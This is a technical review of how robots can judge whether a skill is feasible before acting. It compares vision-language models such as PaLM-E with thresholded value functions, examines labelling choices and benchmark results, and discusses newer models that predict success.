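Robot data made up 8.9% of PaLM-E's training mixture. Data from the kitchen robot, a mobile manipulator, made up 3.1% and also included planning and failure detection, so the share for feasibility questions was even smaller. PaLM-E still answered those questions better after training on the full mixture than after training on the kitchen robot's data alone. A likely reason is that web images teach a model to recognise sponges, cans and drawers in many settings, so it needs only a little robot data to learn how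 to answer feasibility questions.

### Turning an answer into a score

An engineer cannot set a threshold on a bare "yes" or "no". If the program always picks the more probable word, it replies "yes" whether the model gives that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. An engineer who wants fewer false approvals can then change little except the wording of the question.

The most direct remedy is to read the probabilities before the program picks a word. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.24, and spreads the other 0.20 over openings such as "it" or "the". The score is then

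P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70.

Sermanet and colleagues used the confidence of the "yes" and "no" tokens to filter their model's answers about whether a step was complete, and this improved accuracy. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. These probabilities are also less informative when a model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends with "so the sponge is out of reach", the model will give "no" a very high probability even if the decision was close.

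Repeated sampling avoids both problems. The program sends the model the same question many times, picks the words of each answer at random according to their probabilities, and counts the answers. Fourteen "yes" answers out of 20 give a score of 0.70. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so 20 samples can't reliably separate a score of 0.7 from one of 0.6. Twenty samples also take 20 times as much computation as one, which matters when a robot has many skills to check. Sermanet and colleagues list an inference time of over 150 hours for a SayCan planner that needed 30,000 feasibility estimates, even with one query per skill.

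An engineer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This takes one query and works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. Unless training has paired such numbers with observed success rates, the engineer has no reason to expect skills rated 90 to succeed nine times in ten.

### How labels change the meaning of "yes"

Training can make the probability of "yes" match the success rate, but only if the labels record success. Suppose the training data contain many nearly identical scenes from which a policy picks up the sponge seven times in ten, and each label records what happened. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q and "no" the rest, its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

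−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

This loss is lowest when q = 0.7, so the model learns the probability of success, as an undiscounted value function would. But if people label the same images by eye, the model learns how people answer the question. If they all think a robot could pick up the sponge, every label is "yes" and q moves toward 1.

Human judgment is a reasonable standard for anything visible in the image, such as whether a cup is upside down. *PhysVLM* (2025), which tests whether models can tell what a robot arm can reach, had experts label its real-world images by hand. But someone looking at a photograph can't tell that a policy often fumbles grey sponges.

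Labels can also come from what happened next in a recording. In *RoboVQA*, people did office tasks by steering a robot remotely or, in 55% of the recorded episodes, directly, by hand or with a grasping tool. Crowd workers later named each step and marked where it began and ended, and a program generated the questions from these annotations. A "yes" means that a person managed the step, directly or by controlling the robot, so the robot's own policy might still fail at it.

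*Robo2VLM* also starts from remotely controlled demonstrations but takes its answers from the robot's sensor readings, such as the position of the arm. These readings can show what is unclear from a picture, such as whether the gripper has closed on an object, but they still come from attempts under human control.

A simulator can provide exact labels for the conditions it models. In *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to move a gripper around a flat workspace or report that a task was impossible. To make one kind of impossible task, they generated a feasible scene, found a route with a path planner, and placed a barrier across it. For a second kind, they removed part of the barrier to leave a gap that a point could pass through but the gripper could not. A third kind named an object that was missing. The narrow-gap label depends on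 the gripper's size, so "possible" here means possible for a particular robot. The simulator does not model weight or friction.

The easiest way to produce labels is to apply rules to a scene description. A program might label "pick up the sponge" as possible whenever the list of objects includes a sponge and the gripper is empty. A model trained on such labels learns the rule, including its omissions, so it will predict that the robot can pick up a sponge that is glued to the counter. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a pair of NVIDIA models for reasoning about physical scenes, has a related weakness in its training data. A language model that can't process images wrote the examples of step-by-step reasoning from text descriptions of the videos. If a description leaves out the object blocking a drawer, the reasoning is likely to leave it out too.

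The PaLM-E paper does not state where it got the labels for its feasibility question, which is whether the robot's policy can execute the skill. Readers therefore can't tell whether "yes" in the training data meant that the policy had succeeded or that someone thought it would.

### Telling the model about the robot

An off-the-shelf model has no information about a particular robot unless the prompt supplies it, and PhysVLM's test shows how much some of that information can help. The test covers six types of robot arm, four simulated and two real. GPT-4o answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 answered 56.4%. Adding a map of the area the arm could reach raised Claude 3.5's score to 60.3% and the smaller GPT-4o mini's from 52.8% to 59.8%. PhysVLM, a three-billion-parameter model trained for this task, scored 71.0% overall, but its advantage came from the simulated arms. On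 the two real arms it scored 64.1% and 63.0%, slightly below Claude 3.5 with the map, which scored 65.3% and 67.3%. The benefit of specialised training therefore carried over only partly to real arms, while the map helped a general model on both simulated and real ones.

Feedback from failed attempts can also go into the prompt. In *RoboGene*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to invent tasks for specified types of robot, and human operators then tried each task five times by remote control. On average, tasks from GPT-4o succeeded 75% of the time and tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%, compared with 95% for tasks designed by people. The researchers then built a system around GPT-4o that drew on lists of available objects and skills, checked each proposal against the robot's body and stored operators' explanations of failures. One operator explained, for example, that writing the number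 2 fails when two arms face each other, because their left and right are reversed. Tasks from this system succeeded 99% of the time.

The system changed several things at once, so the feedback alone may not explain the gain. Some of the original failures were simple mistakes, since 15% of the objects in GPT-4o's tasks and 52% in Gemini's were not in the list of available objects. People controlled the robots, so the results measure what each robot's body can do, not how often a learned policy would succeed.

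### Question sets since RoboVQA

RoboVQA contains 829,502 video-text pairs from 238 hours of recordings in three office buildings. It separates "discriminative" affordance questions, which ask whether a given action is possible, from "generative" ones, which ask for an action that is possible. Sermanet and colleagues trained a 383-million-parameter model on the data and tested it with one video frame and with 16. Using 16 frames reduced errors by 19% on average across all question types. Video should help with feasibility questions especially when an object was visible a few seconds ago but is now hidden.

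Later projects reused these questions or wrote similar ones. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model that plans before it moves, describes both RoboVQA and ShareRobot, the RoboBrain project's set of more than a million questions. RoboInter includes feasibility questions for training, but its validation files for task planning cover only the next step, the action just performed and whether a step succeeded, so they provide no separate score for feasibility.

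Other question sets use "feasibility" to refer to geometry alone. *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (2025) gives "Can the tissue box fit behind the chair?" as its example of physical feasibility. The answer depends on the box and the chair, not on the robot.

Cosmos-Reason1's benchmark comes closer to PaLM-E's question. It defines action affordance as the ability to judge whether an action, or progress toward a goal, is possible. It has 110 yes-or-no questions taken from RoboVQA and 100 harder ones written for videos from RoboFail, a collection of robot failures. When an action in the RoboVQA questions is impossible, it is usually because the instruction doesn't match the scene or is irrelevant to it. The RoboFail questions include physical obstacles to an action that otherwise makes sense. Both sets also contain questions about whether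 a task is complete, and the published scores combine both kinds of question.

| Model | RoboVQA | RoboFail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 83.8% | 60.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B after reinforcement learning | 86.8% | 62.0% |

With about 100 questions in each set, a five-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance. Most models' scores drop by much more than that from RoboVQA to RoboFail, by up to 25 points. Specialised training raised Cosmos-Reason1-7B's average score across the whole benchmark 11 points above that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, but raised its RoboFail score by only two or three. The researchers attribute this to a lack of similar training examples. A high RoboVQA score is therefore good evidence that a model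 notices when an instruction doesn't fit the scene, but weak evidence that it notices when an object is stuck. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics-ER models for embodied reasoning, which it describes as including intuitive physics and affordances, but the models' main published scores don't measure feasibility separately. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced ERQA, a test of 400 multiple-choice questions in seven categories. The categories include spatial reasoning, pointing and task reasoning, but not feasibility. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports results for pointing, estimating progress and detecting success. One of its examples, in which the model must point to objects that weigh less than ten pounds, comes close to a feasibility question.

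The same report compares two models as planners for robots carrying out long tasks. Planning failed 9% of the time with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 25.5% of the time with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. A planning failure means any wrong plan or instruction, so requests for impossible skills would count, but the report doesn't list them separately. The results also predate Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 30 July 2026, according to the reference list of *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for low-cost robot arms.

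### Where the answers go wrong

Small objects can disappear when the encoder compresses the image. The larger Cosmos-Reason1 model reduces each 448-by-448-pixel video frame to 256 vectors, so each vector covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. If the camera's view is two metres wide, that square is 12.5 centimetres across, about the size of a sponge. A thin cable tying a sponge to the tap would fill only a small part of one or two squares. The Cosmos-Reason1 paper lists missed visual details among the causes of error on RoboFail.

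Hidden objects cause a different problem, because the model has to keep track of something that is no longer in view. The Cosmos-Reason1 paper tested this with simulated videos in which the camera moved around a table and some objects vanished while out of sight. When asked whether an object had disappeared, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 49%, no better than guessing. After training on similar videos, the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason1 model reached 82%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 86%.

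The camera's position affects a model's accuracy even when the relevant object is visible. Gundawar and colleagues asked models about picking up a block that was supporting another block. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in nine of ten scenes from the front, six from the side and three from the agent's viewpoint. A robot with one fixed camera may have only the worst of these views.

Distance and size are harder still. In the same benchmark, most models got none of the simulated scenes right in which an object was the wrong size or shape to rest on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on average over all the constraint tests, got one or two in ten. Scores for reachability were nearly as low. Models may do better on a yes-or-no check than these scores suggest, because the prompts also asked why an action was impossible, and a model that correctly answered "no" may have lost credit for giving the wrong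 reason. In PhysVLM, general models scored 53 to 57% on reachability, which also indicates poor judgment of distance.

The wording of a question can change the result more than the choice of model. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) describes an earlier test in which eight models had to name the right action for an object such as a washing machine. When the prompt named the relevant part, such as the door, accuracy rose by 0.32 to 0.63. Without the part's name, no model did better than it would have by always giving the same answer.

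Sattigeri then removed the image, and GPT-5 lost no accuracy when the prompt named the part, which suggests that it was matching "door" to "pull" from general knowledge. The test covered only 19 objects and measured whether GPT-5 could choose the action that suits a part, not whether it could judge feasibility. But the same check would be useful for feasibility questions. A model could answer "yes" to "Is it possible to pick up the sponge here?" because sponges are usually easy to pick up. If the answers stay the same without the image, the model isn't using the image to judge feasibility.

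Models may also answer "yes" too often. The PaLM-E paper tested PaLI, a vision-language model with no robot training, on whether a skill had succeeded. PaLI's recall was 0.98 and its precision was 0.59, so it recognised nearly every success, but 41% of its "yes" answers were wrong. If half the attempts had succeeded, it would have answered "yes" for about two-thirds of the failures. However, when asked whether a skill was possible, PaLI also answered "no" for many skills that were, so the tendency to answer "yes" depends on the question as well as the model.

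The training data can encourage this habit. Recordings of completed tasks contain many possible actions and few impossible ones, so a model that always answers "yes" will be right most of the time. Jiang and colleagues made 6,000 of the 16,000 episodes in each training stage infeasible, and the Cosmos-Reason1 team balanced the answer options in its reinforcement-learning questions so that the model could not earn rewards by favouring one of them. As with value functions, balancing the examples makes the scores less reliable as probabilities.

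## The 2023 test of PaLM-E against a thresholded value function

The PaLM-E team also made the first direct comparison between a vision-language model and a value function as feasibility checks. In 2023 it had both judge from a kitchen robot's camera image whether a named skill was possible. *PaLM-E* answered in words. The value function, trained with QT-Opt, produced a score, which counted as "yes" if it was above a threshold. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but anyone who repeats the comparison today faces the same design problems.

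A value function was the obvious baseline, because SayCan had relied on one a year earlier. After the test, Xia, who worked on both SayCan and PaLM-E, still taught in the lecture *Embodied Reasoning Through Planning with Language and Vision Foundation Models* (2023) that reinforcement learning encodes a robot's affordances in the value function.

The test covered six checks, four of them versions of PaLM-E with 12 billion parameters.

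| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI, no robot training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| QT-Opt value function with a threshold | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PaLM-E, one robot, no pretraining | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| PaLM-E, one robot, pretrained, frozen | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| PaLM-E, full mixture, pretrained, frozen | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| PaLM-E, full mixture, pretrained, unfrozen | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

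"One robot" means the model was trained only on the kitchen robot's data, and "full mixture" adds data from the web and two other robots. Pretrained versions started with an image encoder and a language model already trained on other data. "Frozen" applies only to the language model. The F1 of 0.91 in the last row is slightly too high, since a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 give 0.90, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.

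### From rates to mistakes

Precision and recall are easier to judge as counts of mistakes. The paper doesn't give the mix of cases, so the counts below assume 100 feasible and 100 infeasible ones. With a recall of 0.67, the value function approves 67 of the feasible skills. Those 67 make up 60% of its approvals, so it approves 67 / 0.60, or about 112, skills in total, and 45 of them are infeasible. In general, for precision P and recall R,

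false approvals = 100 × R × (1 − P) / P.

| Check | False refusals (of 100) | False approvals (of 100) | Right answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI | 31 | 52 | 117 |
| QT-Opt value function | 33 | 45 | 122 |
| PaLM-E, one robot, no pretraining | 65 | 17 | 118 |
| PaLM-E, one robot, pretrained, frozen | 31 | 8 | 161 |
| PaLM-E, full mixture, frozen | 20 | 4 | 176 |
| PaLM-E, full mixture, unfrozen | 12 | 8 | 180 |
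| Always "yes" | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The unfrozen model has the best F1, but the frozen one makes about half as many false approvals. Unfreezing the language model gained eight correct approvals but also added about four false ones. If a failed attempt could break something, an engineer might well prefer the frozen version.

A check that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67 on this set. Its F1 would be higher than the value function's, although it would stop none of the 100 infeasible attempts and the value function would stop 55. F1 is also misleading for the version of PaLM-E without pretraining, which has by far the lowest F1 but gives about as many correct answers as PaLI and the value function. This version answers "no" much more often, and F1 does not count correct "no" answers.

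### What each kind of training contributed

The first version of *PaLM-E* gives the same precision and recall figures but doesn't describe the test scenes. The later conference version adds that the scenes differed from the training data in background, furniture and lighting. It also gives F1 scores for familiar scenes, which the team kept out of training but whose backgrounds, lighting and objects were similar to those in the training data.

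| Version of PaLM-E | F1, familiar scenes | F1, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, no pretraining | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| One robot, pretrained, frozen | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Full mixture, frozen | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Full mixture, unfrozen | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Pretraining made the largest difference. The version without it did badly even in familiar scenes, so it had failed to learn the task. The pretrained version had the same robot data and scored 0.97 in those scenes. Each version used either both pretrained parts, the image encoder and the language model, or neither, so these results don't isolate the effect of each part.

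Training on robot data mainly reduced the number of infeasible skills the model approved. PaLI and the pretrained PaLM-E trained further on one robot's data both approved 69 of the 100 feasible skills, but PaLI also approved 52 infeasible ones, while PaLM-E approved only eight. The two are different models, although this PaLM-E's image encoder came from the PaLI project. A cleaner comparison would have used PaLM-E before any robot training, but the table doesn't include that version.

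Another experiment supports the point about robot data. The team replaced PaLM-E's image encoder with a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. With CLIP frozen, the system answered 81.6% of the feasibility questions about familiar scenes correctly. Training CLIP along with the rest of the system raised accuracy to 95.2%, removing about three-quarters of the errors. General-purpose image features therefore contain much of the information needed to judge feasibility, but adapting them to the task still helps a good deal.

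The full mixture added little in familiar scenes, where the one-robot version already scored close to the maximum, but it raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.87 in unfamiliar ones. The web data is the more likely cause of that gain, but the mixture also added data from two more robots. When the team increased the share of robot data from about 10% to 100%, accuracy on feasibility questions rose slightly, from 96.3% to 98.2%, so web data gave no advantage in that test. But the test used familiar scenes, where varied backgrounds matter least.

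The case for unfreezing the language model is weaker. In unfamiliar scenes, unfreezing it slightly improved answers about whether a skill was feasible but clearly worsened answers about whether a skill had succeeded. In familiar scenes, it barely changed either. Because the two questions are so similar, these opposite effects suggest that the small gain on feasibility might not recur with other data.

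### Did general training explain the gain?

PaLI, which was trained on images and text from the web, had an F1 of 0.62, against 0.63 for the value function. This suggests that general vision-language training can't explain PaLM-E's advantage by itself, though the evidence is limited to one model from 2022 and one wording of the question. Robot data alone can't explain it either, because PaLM-E scored only 0.46 with robot data and no pretraining, and the large gain appeared when the model had both.

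Even this leaves open whether the check needed a large language model. Training a network with 12 billion parameters on only a little robot data is a poor test of how much a network can learn from that data. A small network trained only to answer feasibility questions might have done much better, but the team didn't include one.

It did include such specialists in the companion test, on whether a skill had succeeded. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on the data scored 0.65. A method with two CLIP models and relabelled training examples scored 0.89, close to PaLM-E's 0.91. That method had more information than PaLM-E and was designed for this task. Still, its score suggests that good labels can make up for most of the difference in model size. The gain that *Q-Transformer* later got from relabelling suggests that better labels also help value functions.

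Unlike the other two models, PaLM-E was trained on the question used in the test, with the expected answers. QT-Opt trains a network to choose good movements, and the team turned its scores into answers afterward. PaLI received the question without any robot examples. If the labels followed a convention, such as counting a skill as impossible when it is already complete, only PaLM-E could have learned it from its training data. Some of its gain may therefore reflect familiarity with the labels rather than better judgment of the scene.

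### The size and mix of the test set

Neither version of the paper gives the number of test questions. If there were 100 infeasible cases, the difference between 45 and 8 false approvals would be far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 8 and 4 would not. With 20 cases, the frozen and unfrozen versions would differ by about one false approval. A small test set would therefore leave PaLM-E's advantage over the value function fairly secure but make the ranking of its two best versions close to meaningless.

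The share of feasible cases is also unreported, but PaLI's results limit it. PaLI approved about 52 infeasible cases for every 100 feasible cases in the set, so the set must have contained at least that many infeasible cases. If the team scored every check on the same set, at most about two-thirds of the cases were feasible.

Within that limit, the value function could have been useless or fairly good:

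- With 52 infeasible cases per 100 feasible ones, it approved 86% of the infeasible skills and 67% of the feasible ones, which is worse than guessing.
- With 100, as in the table of counts, it approved 45% of the infeasible skills.
- With 300, it approved 15% of them, which would be a useful check.

The comparison with PaLM-E is more stable. The number of false approvals per 100 feasible cases follows from precision and recall alone, so the frozen model with the full mixture would make about a tenth as many as the value function under any mix of feasible and infeasible cases. The mix could still have affected the comparison, because a model trained on labelled questions learns how often the answer is "yes". This would have helped PaLM-E if the proportion in the test matched the training data, and hurt it if the proportion was very different.

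### One threshold, one point

The paper doesn't give the value function's threshold or explain how the team chose it. A poor choice would have favoured PaLM-E. If the team instead tried many thresholds on the test cases and kept the best, the value function had an unfair advantage.

Some evidence counts against the second possibility. A threshold of zero would have approved every case. If half the cases were feasible, that would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than the published 0.63. So either the team did not pick the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set, or fewer than about 46% of the cases were feasible, in which case approving everything would have scored less than 0.63.

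No threshold could have made the value function match PaLM-E with the full mixture, which approved 80 or 88 feasible skills with only four or eight false approvals. Raising the threshold can only remove approvals, so the value function would still have approved at most 67 of every 100 feasible skills. Lowering it can only add approvals, so there would still have been at least 45 false ones.

The same reasoning limits its F1. In the best imaginable case, a slightly lower threshold would have admitted all 33 of the feasible skills it had refused and no further infeasible ones. F1 can also be written as twice the correct approvals divided by that number plus all the mistakes, so the result would be

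F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 45) = 0.82.

A higher threshold could have given at most 0.80, by removing every false approval and no correct one. Both limits hold for any mix of cases. The choice of threshold could therefore explain the lead of the one-robot version, at 0.78, but not the lead of the two full-mixture versions, at 0.87 and 0.91. These limits assume one threshold for all skills. Discounting gives slow skills lower values than quick ones, so a separate threshold for each skill might have done better.

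An engineer who can accept many refusals might want a threshold at which the value function approves only 40% of feasible skills but is nearly always right when it approves one. A full precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, would show whether such a threshold exists, but the published figures don't. The highest scores may be the most reliable, or they may include the overestimates that value functions tend to produce in unfamiliar scenes.

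PaLM-E's answers also give only a single point for each version. The frozen and unfrozen versions might lie on nearly the same curve, with the unfrozen one just answering "yes" more often. Scoring the probability of "yes" at several thresholds would have shown whether they do.

### Whose feasibility did the values measure?

Each method in the test predicted whether the robot's policy could execute a skill in the scene. The policy was RT-1, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained to imitate about 130,000 successful human demonstrations. This training does not produce a value function, so the QT-Opt values must have described some other policy. The PaLM-E paper does not identify that policy or the data behind it.

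The paper cites Kalashnikov and colleagues for the baseline, but their QT-Opt system only grasped objects, and they left other skills to future work. A value function that accepts the name of a skill would need a later extension, most likely SayCan's. *Q-Transformer* later reported precision, recall and F1 for SayCan's values that are each within 0.01 of the figures here. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that both teams tested the same network.

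If the baseline did use SayCan's values, it had the same two mismatches as SayCan, because the values came from simulated attempts and described a different policy from the one controlling the robot. These mismatches would have favoured PaLM-E. A value function trained on RT-1's own attempts, including the failures, would have been a stronger baseline.

How much this matters depends on where the labels came from, which the paper also omits. "Possible for a competent robot" and "RT-1 will succeed" are almost the same in familiar surroundings, where RT-1 succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had trained on, but they differ more when the surroundings change. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-1's success rate fell to 83% when they added distracting objects and to 59% in new kitchens and on unfamiliar counter surfaces. The tasks in the new kitchens were presumably no less possible for a competent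 robot.

SayCan showed a similar split between choosing sensible skills and carrying them out. When Ahn and colleagues moved their robot from the mock kitchen to a real one, the share of requests it planned correctly fell only from 84% to 81%, but the share it completed fell from 74% to 60%.

The test of PaLM-E used scenes with new backgrounds, furniture and lighting, much like those in which RT-1 had performed poorly. Suppose RT-1 would succeed at 59 of 100 skills that look possible in such scenes. If the labels recorded its attempts, a check that approved all 100 would have a precision of 0.59. To reach 0.95, as the frozen PaLM-E did, a check would have to predict from one image which attempts would fail. A precision of 0.95 would be much easier to reach if the labels were based on what people could see in the image. The high score is therefore some evidence that the labels recorded whether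 a skill looked possible, but the PaLM-E and RT-1 scenes may have differed in difficulty.

Each possible source of labels would have biased the test. Labels based on human judgment of images favour a vision-language model, and they penalise a value function for correctly predicting a failure that people can't foresee. Labels based on the outcomes of RT-1's attempts would have favoured PaLM-E if its training labels also came from RT-1, because the value function had learned from another policy. Labels based on the outcomes of that other policy's attempts would have favoured the value function.

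Completed skills also complicate the comparison. When people rated recorded attempts for SayCan, they could mark a skill as infeasible if the robot couldn't do it or if it was already done. If the PaLM-E test used similar labels, they would have counted against a thresholded value function, which lacks SayCan's separate rule against repeating a completed skill.

The team could have avoided much of this uncertainty by running RT-1 several times from each scene and comparing both checks with the observed success rates. This would have been expensive but feasible, since Brohan and colleagues had already run more than 3,000 real-world trials of RT-1 and competing policies.

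The team also didn't use PaLM-E's feasibility answers to stop the robot. When PaLM-E planned tasks in a real kitchen, it chose each skill itself, and no separate check filtered its choices. The team judged those runs qualitatively, so it didn't measure how many failed attempts a better feasibility check would have prevented.

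## Comparisons and combinations since 2023

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the PaLM-E comparison by scoring a vision-language model and a value function on the same feasibility labels before the robot moves. One reason may be that the two are no longer clearly separate. A value function is defined by the quantity it predicts and a vision-language model by its inputs and outputs, so one network can be both. Researchers now train vision-language models to output a probability of success, and they build value functions on the internal vectors (features) that a large model computes from an image or an instruction.

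*RoboFQE* (2026) combines vision-language models and value functions in another way. It estimates how good a policy is from recordings alone, by fitting a Q-function to features from the image encoder DINOv3. If the recorded attempts aren't labeled as successes or failures, a vision-language model labels each one from its final image.

Some recent definitions of value are closer to feasibility than QT-Opt's. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines its Q-function as the probability that the task eventually succeeds if the robot makes the next few proposed movements and then continues with its existing policy. Unlike SayCan's value functions, this Q-function evaluates the policy that will move the robot.

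Few of these systems check feasibility before the robot moves. Most score each step while the robot is working, and some judge the attempt afterward. Later estimates can draw on more information, so high accuracy over a whole attempt is weak evidence that the first estimate is accurate.

### The closest test before the first movement

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, predicted whether a robot's next skill would succeed in the scene left by an earlier skill. They made each prediction before the skill started, then compared it with whether the policy succeeded or failed. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, working in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen.

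To measure where the arm usually goes, they ran each skill on its own, kept 37 to 89 successful runs of each, and divided the space around the robot into one-centimetre cubes. For each cube, they recorded the share of runs in which the arm, the gripper or a carried object passed through it. If an earlier skill has left a drawer open, adding up these shares over the cubes the drawer occupies gives the expected overlap between the drawer and the arm's path. A small model fitted to recorded outcomes then predicts the probability of success from this overlap and any error in the arm's starting posture.

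On 429 cases, this fitted model had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.793 for the best of the prompted vision-language models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 0.054 to 0.162. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, which avoids one weakness of the 2023 test.

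In one example, with the middle drawer open, five of the nine skills that could come next succeeded in at most four of ten attempts, while three succeeded in at least nine. The vision-language model Qwen4-Max judged nearly all nine to be blocked, including turning on the stove, which worked every time. This may be because an open drawer is easy to recognise in the image, but the image doesn't show the path this policy's arm will take.

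The fitted model is not a value function. It suits a kitchen where most of the remaining failures were collisions, but it could not predict a slipping grip. It also used outcome data that the vision-language models lacked. The result is good evidence that measurements of a particular policy can predict its success better than general knowledge can, but it does not show whether a value function learned from images would have done as well.

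*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) also estimates the chance of success before the robot starts. It scores each step of several candidate plans, using a model that has learned from failures.

### Vision-language models trained to predict success

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, into a value function called eVTA₀. The model receives the task description and the most recent camera images, followed by a special marker. A small added network converts the model's vector for that marker into a number between 0 and 1, so the model doesn't need to generate text.

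Training uses temporal-difference learning without a discount, which relies on a property of probabilities. Let p(t) be the chance of eventual success given all the images up to step t. Then, on average over what might happen next,

E[p(t + 1)] = p(t).

The estimate for the next step is therefore a fair training target for the current step, and the target for the last step is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training method recovers the true probability of success at every step. At the first image, that probability is the policy's feasibility in that scene.

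The trained model differs from the ideal in two ways. It receives a short window of recent images instead of the full history, and some failed attempts have targets softened from 0 to a higher value, which may raise its estimates. The main experiments use it during and at the end of attempts, with no separate score for the first image.

The table compares eVTA₀ with other models on a mix of successful and failed attempts from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld. "Error" is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome. "Ranking" is Kendall's τ, which is near 1 when successes score above failures and near 0 when scores and outcomes are unrelated.

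| Model | Error, LIBERO | Ranking, LIBERO | Error, MetaWorld | Ranking, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted for progress | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scored by token probability | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Robometer | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Both prompted models did worse on both benchmarks than a model that always answered 0.5, which would have an error of 0.25. Part of the reason is that GPT-5 is prompted to estimate how far the task has progressed, and a robot can get 90% of the way through a task and still fail.

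Robometer is a model trained on robot recordings to compare attempts. Fine-tuning it on the test benchmarks raised its ranking score on LIBERO from 0.03 to 0.85, a gain much larger than its remaining gap to eVTA₀. Data from the robot's own setting therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two models' training methods. The fine-tuned Robometer tracked progress over time better than eVTA₀ on successful demonstrations from LIBERO, but slightly worse on MetaWorld.

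Labels can make a value model useless as a feasibility check even if it works well for monitoring. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses a small network built on DINOv3 features to monitor a two-armed robot making sandwiches. The network scores the task throughout the attempt, using the last eight seconds of images. A common labelling method gives every frame of a failed attempt a value of 0. *ValueFormer* instead labels a failed attempt with rising values, as in a success, until the stage where the mistake happened, and with declining values after that. Frames from before the mistake look normal, so labelling them as failures would cause false alarms. But because early frames get the same labels whether the attempt fails or succeeds, the network isn't trained to predict failure before the robot starts.

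ValueFormer's labels give the first frame of a typical attempt a value of about 0.23, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. If a policy succeeds seven times in ten from one scene and never from another, first-frame labels of 1 for success and 0 for failure would average 0.7 and 0, but ValueFormer's would average about 0.23 in both scenes. Its score can therefore help an operator notice that an attempt to make a sandwich is going wrong, but not decide whether to start it.

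### Signs of success inside a policy

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn to imitate movements without being trained to predict success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' features contain information about success anyway. They kept the models' parameters fixed and fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the features, to a target value at every frame of 1,400 successful and failed attempts from LIBERO-Goal. The target was 0 throughout a failed attempt. In a successful one, it was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, so it rose to 1 at the end.

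The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that each probe explained.

| Source of features | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, an image encoder | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

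DINOv2 and CLIP came close to the robot policies without any robot training, so most of this information is probably visible in the image rather than specific to the policy. Even an untrained random projection explained a good deal.

A probe could do well by recognising an easy task or working out how much time has passed. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, so neither cue could distinguish them. The targets in each pair were at least 0.2 apart. The main π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94% of 4,605 pairs, and ten versions of the probe averaged 92%. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%.

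Speed might explain some of the 94%. If one successful attempt has 10 steps left and another has 60, their targets are 0.90 and 0.55, so they can form a valid pair even though both succeed. The 94% therefore measures a mixture of recognising success and recognising a fast attempt.

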